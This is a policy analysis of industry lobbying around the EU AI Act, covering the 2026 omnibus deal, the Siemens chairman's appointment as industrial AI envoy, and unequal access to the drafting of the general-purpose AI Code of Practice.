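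The closest match between an industry request and the Commission's proposal concerns the duty to register systems exempted through the high-risk filter in a public database. Dot Europe, a trade association whose members include the large US platforms, asked the Commission to drop that duty and named the article containing it. DigitalEurope wanted to abolish registration altogether. The Commission proposed deleting the paragraph of that article that sets out the duty. Microsoft had made a very similar suggestion in 2023, that companies keep their assessments to themselves and show them to authorities on request. The two groups critical of the change say that it would remove "any possibility of public oversight". The public would have lost access to information about these systems in the database, but authorities could still have requested the documentation.

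DigitalEurope wanted the high-risk rules to start at least 12 months after the technical standards were published. CCIA, another association of tech companies, asked for the same interval after guidance or standards, and Meta wanted to pause the whole Act. The Commission tied the start to the standards, but it allowed only six months' grace for most high-risk uses and set a final deadline that applied whether or not the standards were ready. It also had a practical reason for the delay, because the European standards bodies were badly late and companies would have had to comply without knowing in detail what compliance required. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness had great influence in Brussels, had also called for a pause. The watchdogs attribute the delay to a campaign by Big Tech and the Trump administration, but employers, manufacturers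 and several governments would have welcomed it without that campaign.

The third match is about sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. The Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias. Google asked to extend this to all AI systems and general-purpose models, and the Commission proposed a broad extension. The clause covers only work on bias, so the groups overstate it when they describe the result as using people's sensitive data "to train AI". They are more convincing when they cite research suggesting that such corrections often don't work, in which case companies would collect more sensitive data for little benefit.

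### Siemens and the deal of 7 May 2026

Parliament and the Council agreed on the AI omnibus on 7 May 2026. The rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, education and policing, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI built into products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and toys, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The negotiators restored the registration duty that the Commission had wanted to delete, so the lobbying request that the proposal had matched most closely failed. They also restored a stricter test for using sensitive data. The January comparison alone therefore overstates what the lobbying achieved.

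Siemens, which makes industrial machinery and the software that runs it, did better. It wanted AI in these products to be regulated under the laws for each sector instead of the AI Act. The May deal largely did this for machinery, by leaving the Commission to add AI requirements under the EU's machinery law. Stan (2026) wrote in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire* that Siemens had helped roll back the AI Act. Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who had led Parliament's work on the Act, also said that Siemens had lobbied to soften parts of it, according to Padovanews' *Hagemann Snabe’s Influence on EU Policy*. But VDMA, the association of German machine builders, which represents thousands of firms, wanted the same change. Siemens was among the most vocal companies in a large and well-connected industry, and nobody has shown how much its lobbying added to that of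 the others.

### The envoy for industrial AI

On 3 June 2026, less than four weeks after the deal, the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens, as its special envoy for industrial AI. Snabe, who is Danish and formerly co-led the software company SAP, advises Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on speeding up the use of AI in industry.

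Euronews (2026) reported that 41 centre-left MEPs had raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The Good Lobby, Transparency International EU, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl asked the Commission to withdraw the appointment in a joint letter dated 10 June (The Good Lobby, *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy*, 2026). The letter cites Commission rules under which a commissioner must make sure that a special adviser's outside activities don't conflict with the job. Besides Siemens, the groups objected to Snabe's board seats at Bloom Energy, which supplies on-site power to data centres, and at Temasek, an investment fund with holdings across the digital industry. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory later said that Snabe owned "millions of euros worth of stock" in AI companies.

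The Commission answered in its press release, *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, that its own staff did not have his expertise to the same extent. Its spokesman Balazs Ujvari promised "very solid, robust, and targeted safeguards", according to Eunews (2026). The most concrete was that Snabe would suspend his role on several boards, including those of Google Cloud and the software company C3.ai, until his term ends in March 2027 (Agence Europe, *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place*, 2026). He remained chair of Siemens, the company at the centre of the complaint.

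Another spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the envoy had no legislative role, and Snabe can't draft or vote on laws. But the European Commission's description of the job includes contributing to "strategic policy considerations" so that innovation and EU legislation fit together, which is close to the question Siemens had been lobbying on. The appointment came after the May deal, so it can't have affected the deal's terms. It could still affect the AI requirements for machinery, which the Commission has yet to write.

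The four groups got no reply to their letter. On 10 September 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions, opened an inquiry into the missing reply and asked the Commission to answer the groups (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*). A case that the Ombudsman published on 12 November concerns the alleged conflict of interest itself (European Ombudsman, 2026, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations*). The Ombudsman's office files it under failure to deal properly with conflicts of interest, but this category describes the complaint and is not a ruling on it.

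## Who had access to the drafting of the Code of Practice

The December 2023 deal on the AI Act left the Code of Practice to specify which systemic risks providers had to assess and how they should test for them. Anyone who had lost an argument over the Act could therefore raise it again. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, accused the drafters of bringing back ideas that legislators had "debated and rejected". Civil society groups complained that later drafts moved the job of checking for risks from model providers to the firms that build on their models, as the US companies had wanted all along.

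Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. They included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the former MEP Marietje Schaake. The AI Office chose them for their expertise and required them to have no financial interests in the matter. Work began in September 2024 with about 1,000 participants. A participant's chronology, *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, dates the three drafts to 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The final text was published on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

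### Workshops and plenaries

All participants could comment in writing, but the meetings were much less equal. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) counts 427 written submissions to the opening consultation and 354 to the survey on the first draft.

Model providers had a dedicated workshop before the first draft, according to a Commission notice reposted by theinternetofthings.eu as *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. The chairs and vice-chairs led more workshops for providers between drafts. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, draws on interviews with participants and leaked lobby papers. It says that 15 US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the reported list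 of invited companies, which also included Mistral.

About 350 other organisations took part only in the working groups and plenaries. They submitted questions beforehand through the app Slido, and other participants voted on the questions. The AI Office normally took the top ten, though some participants said it sidestepped controversial ones. The audience could not unmute themselves or write in a chat. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, said participants could respond to speakers only with emojis.

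They also found it hard to organise. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants, didn't get one, and wrote down the names she saw on the screen so that she could look for allies afterwards. Participants told the watchdogs that the AI Office had promised to share minutes of the provider workshops and never did. Everyone had the same deadlines, but they were harder to meet for small organisations, which often had one or two people following the whole process. The second draft was published six days before Christmas, and comments were due on 15 January.

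Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Van der Geest said that at the workshop, the organisers told the groups that only minor changes were still possible.

The Commission rejected the criticism. Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* reports that its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said nobody had received "structural favouring" and all participants could engage "through the same channels". The Commission's own account contradicts the second claim. Its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) offers "dedicated workshops" to model providers and national governments, but says only that the chairs "plan to invite" civil society and downstream industry to others. Downstream industry means the companies that build on the models, so many European businesses were also offered less.

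### The case for giving providers more access

Under Article 56 of the Act, the AI Office "may invite all providers of general-purpose AI models" to take part in drawing up codes of practice, while civil society, academia, other industry and independent experts "may support the process". That wording permits separate workshops for providers and doesn't oblige the AI Office to involve anyone else. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the watchdogs that the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise", because the AI Office had included civil society without having to and had given providers direct access in return.

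There is also a practical case for involving the providers in the drafting, since only they can say whether a proposed test is feasible on their models, and they would have to run it.

At a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Providers were indeed fewer than one in ten of the organisations involved. But they could discuss drafts directly with the people writing them, so they didn't need many allies in the plenaries, where nobody could speak.

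None of this explains why the AI Office couldn't have held a civil society workshop in the autumn of 2024, or circulated the minutes.

### The last months

Comments on the third draft closed on 30 March 2025, and the chairs then worked on the final version in private. The companies still had access to the Commission. In May, Amazon, IBM, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI met Werner Stengg, a member of commissioner Henna Virkkunen's cabinet. According to minutes quoted in *US tech giants ask European Commission for 'simplest possible' AI code* (Kroet, 2025), they wanted a Code that was "as simple as possible", stayed within the Act and gave signatories enough time to adapt.

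In June 2025, Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society made a more serious accusation. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, they wrote that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and "exclusive access to the latest version of the text". They named no source. Five MEPs who had worked on the Act or followed it closely, including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, made a similar complaint after the Code came out. In a letter quoted by Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they wrote that most providers had "reportedly" received the full final draft, while Parliament was not consulted on significant late changes. The MEPs objected to the removal of public transparency measures and to weaker rules on assessing risks.

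The May meeting is well documented. People close to the process twice alleged that there was also early access to the text, but this is not well documented. If the allegation is true, the early access matters more than the workshops, because by then nobody else could respond.

### Two provisions from draft to final text

The watchdogs' report appeared before the final Code, so it can't show which changes the final version kept. The table tracks two provisions that the companies wanted to weaken.

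| Provision | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale, illegal discrimination | One of five risks that signatories had to treat as systemic | Moved to a list of other risks for "potential consideration" | Not one of the four risks that signatories must always assess, but still a possible systemic risk |
| Copyright checks on datasets from third parties | "Reasonable and proportionate efforts" to get assurances and check them | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | No separate measure |

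The second draft gave examples of how discrimination could arise. A model might make high-stakes decisions about large numbers of people, or pass on a bias to many products that other firms build with it. Google and Microsoft sent governments papers that argued, in identical words, that this risk should be optional. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the two rivals coordinated their positions. They may instead have both copied the same trade association text.

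The third draft did what they had asked. Providers now had to examine discrimination only if they could reasonably foresee it and if it was "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. According to Fortune (2025), MEPs protested to Virkkunen that the draft presented mandatory duties as "entirely voluntary". Child-protection and rights groups made a similar protest in *Civil society's urgent warning* (5Rights Foundation, 2025), which also covered child sexual abuse material. The second draft had already put that material on its weaker list, but it at least committed signatories to considering everything on that list.

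This is better evidence of influence than most of the matches between lobby papers and the Act, because drafts exist from before and after the request. But there is also a legal argument for the change. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and on this argument discrimination against job applicants doesn't qualify, because a small, cheap model can do it too. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, calls this reading too narrow. It argues that the most advanced models amplify existing risks because so many applications rely on them. The Act's definition mentions both reach and fundamental rights, so the drafters could have defended either version. They chose the one the companies had requested, but they could have reached it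 from the definition alone.

The final Code reversed part of the change. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that providers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, explains that providers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. An appendix to the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) gives non-discrimination as an example. A provider must therefore consider discrimination, but it makes the first judgement about whether the risk from its own model is systemic. If it decides the risk isn't systemic, the detailed duties to test for and reduce that risk don't apply.

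On copyright, the watchdogs overstate the change between the second and third drafts. They say a duty of "due diligence" became mere "reasonable efforts". But the heading of that measure in the second draft already began "Make reasonable efforts", and its text expressly ruled out checking datasets work by work. The unsigned industry paper also asked for "reasonable efforts", a phrase already in the draft.

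The third draft removed some substantive requirements. The second draft required a provider buying a dataset to ask the seller about the copyright status of the contents, consider whether the answers were plausible, and examine random samples if it lacked sufficient assurances. The third only required the provider to try to obtain adequate information. The final copyright chapter has no measure on third-party datasets, which goes further than the industry paper had requested. Signatories still need a policy for complying with copyright law, and that law still applies to the data they buy.

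Other copyright rules survived or became firmer. Signatories must not bypass paywalls when collecting web data and must exclude known piracy sites. They must also take technical steps to stop their models from unlawfully reproducing protected works, and prohibit infringing uses in their terms. The tech association CCIA said the copyright section "has worsened" (Stieffatre, *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*). The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, welcomed several improvements. Publishers and authors had also lobbied hard, which probably explains why the changes to the copyright chapter didn't all favour one side.

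### Washington, deregulation and the need for signatures

Like the companies, the US government pressed for a lighter Code. In April 2025 its mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter calling the Code too burdensome. The letter came too late to influence the third draft, which was published in March. But in February Vice-President JD Vance had already warned in Paris that regulation could "kill" AI, and the Trump administration had threatened tariffs over foreign taxes and fines on American tech companies.

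The Commission was changing course too. At the same Paris summit, a week after Meta and Google had criticised the Code, Virkkunen promised that it would not create "any extra burden". Her promise may have been a response to lobbying or part of the Commission's wider programme of cutting rules. The companies had adapted their arguments to that programme, and the two causes are hard to separate because each reinforced the other.

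Because the Code was voluntary, the companies could refuse to sign it, an advantage they had lacked in the negotiations on the Act. Meta announced in February 2025, five months before the text was final, that it wouldn't sign, and Google cast doubt on its participation. A civil society representative told the watchdogs that without the companies' signatures the Code would be "a joke", so the drafters wanted to give them "enough to get them to sign".

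Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission had more power than it was using. It could approve the Code by a legal act that gave the Code general validity across the EU, whether or not companies signed it. A company that didn't sign would still have to comply with the Act and prove that its own methods were good enough. On this view, the companies' threat worked largely because the Commission had made the number of signatures its measure of success. That seems right, although a new and fairly small office would have had difficulty enforcing a Code that every major provider had rejected.

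### The contractors

The AI Office also paid outside firms to help run the process. It gave the contract to the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. All three had ties to model providers:

- Wavestone helped French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot assistant and won a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, while it was working on the Code. It was also a partner of Amazon's cloud business.
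- Accenture, which calls itself a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, bought Intellera in April 2024.
- CEPS had Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year.

According to people who dealt with them, the contractors managed relations with participants, handled communications, collected questions for meetings, and reviewed or summarised written comments used in the drafting. The last task is the most sensitive because, with hundreds of submissions and a few weeks between drafts, the chairs may have relied on summaries, which could leave things out. Nobody has produced an example of a contractor slanting a summary.

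Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied conflict-of-interest rules for the European Parliament, told the watchdogs that such ties do "not necessarily and automatically" amount to a conflict of interest. The Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants. He thought the arrangement could still be problematic from a democratic point of view, and asked whether the firms had declared their ties and whether the Commission had checked them.

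The Commission didn't answer those questions before the report appeared, and Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, citing its customers' privacy. In June 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman. They argued that the Commission should have rejected contractors with a commercial stake in the rules, according to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the two groups said the Commission had not responded to their follow-up questions either.

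There is no sign of a published decision on the complaint. The complaint isn't among the key cases in the European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) or the three ongoing AI inquiries described in The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. The Ombudsman may have dismissed it or never opened an inquiry.

### The energy exemption

One of those three inquiries concerns the Code, but not the contractors. The Code exempts providers from the Act's duty to document energy use in some cases where they lack the data. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP, complained that a voluntary code can't waive a legal duty, according to *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission had told him that it could only judge whether the Code as a whole was adequate, not amend parts of it.

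The European Ombudsman opened the inquiry on 19 February 2026. Her office's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* says that she asked the Commission to explain this position and how it would decide whether to give the Code general validity. Google and Meta had opposed environmental reporting in 2023, and the unsigned industry paper called the second draft's energy disclosures disproportionate. This opposition does not show that industry wrote the exemption, and the inquiry concerns whether the exemption is lawful, not who asked for it.

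### Who signed, and what the Code has done since

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral had committed to signing by the end of July 2025. Amazon also signed, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act, much the same objection Meta had made to the second draft. Benifei told Andrews that providers had obtained "important concessions" in the final text and had no excuse for not upholding it.

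The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, including through fines, since August 2026. Its only known steps so far are requests for information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions overlap with much of the Code's safety chapter, which both companies signed, but the underlying duties come from the Act and also bind Meta.

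In November 2026 The Future Society, Pour Demain and others urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The outside audits dropped from the Act would have provided some of that checking.

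Signatories now have a taskforce with the AI Office to discuss how to apply the Code. Civil society has seats, alongside businesses, on the Act's Advisory Forum, which first met in June 2026, almost a year after the Code was finished. In November the Forum's members elected a co-chair from each side: Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology's European branch and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese AI company Starkdata. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, the AI Office briefed members on its enforcement work and asked for ideas on AI companions and AI agents. The Forum gives members more regular access than the plenaries did, and they can evidently speak. But it is only advisory and covers the whole Act, while the taskforce deals only with the Code.
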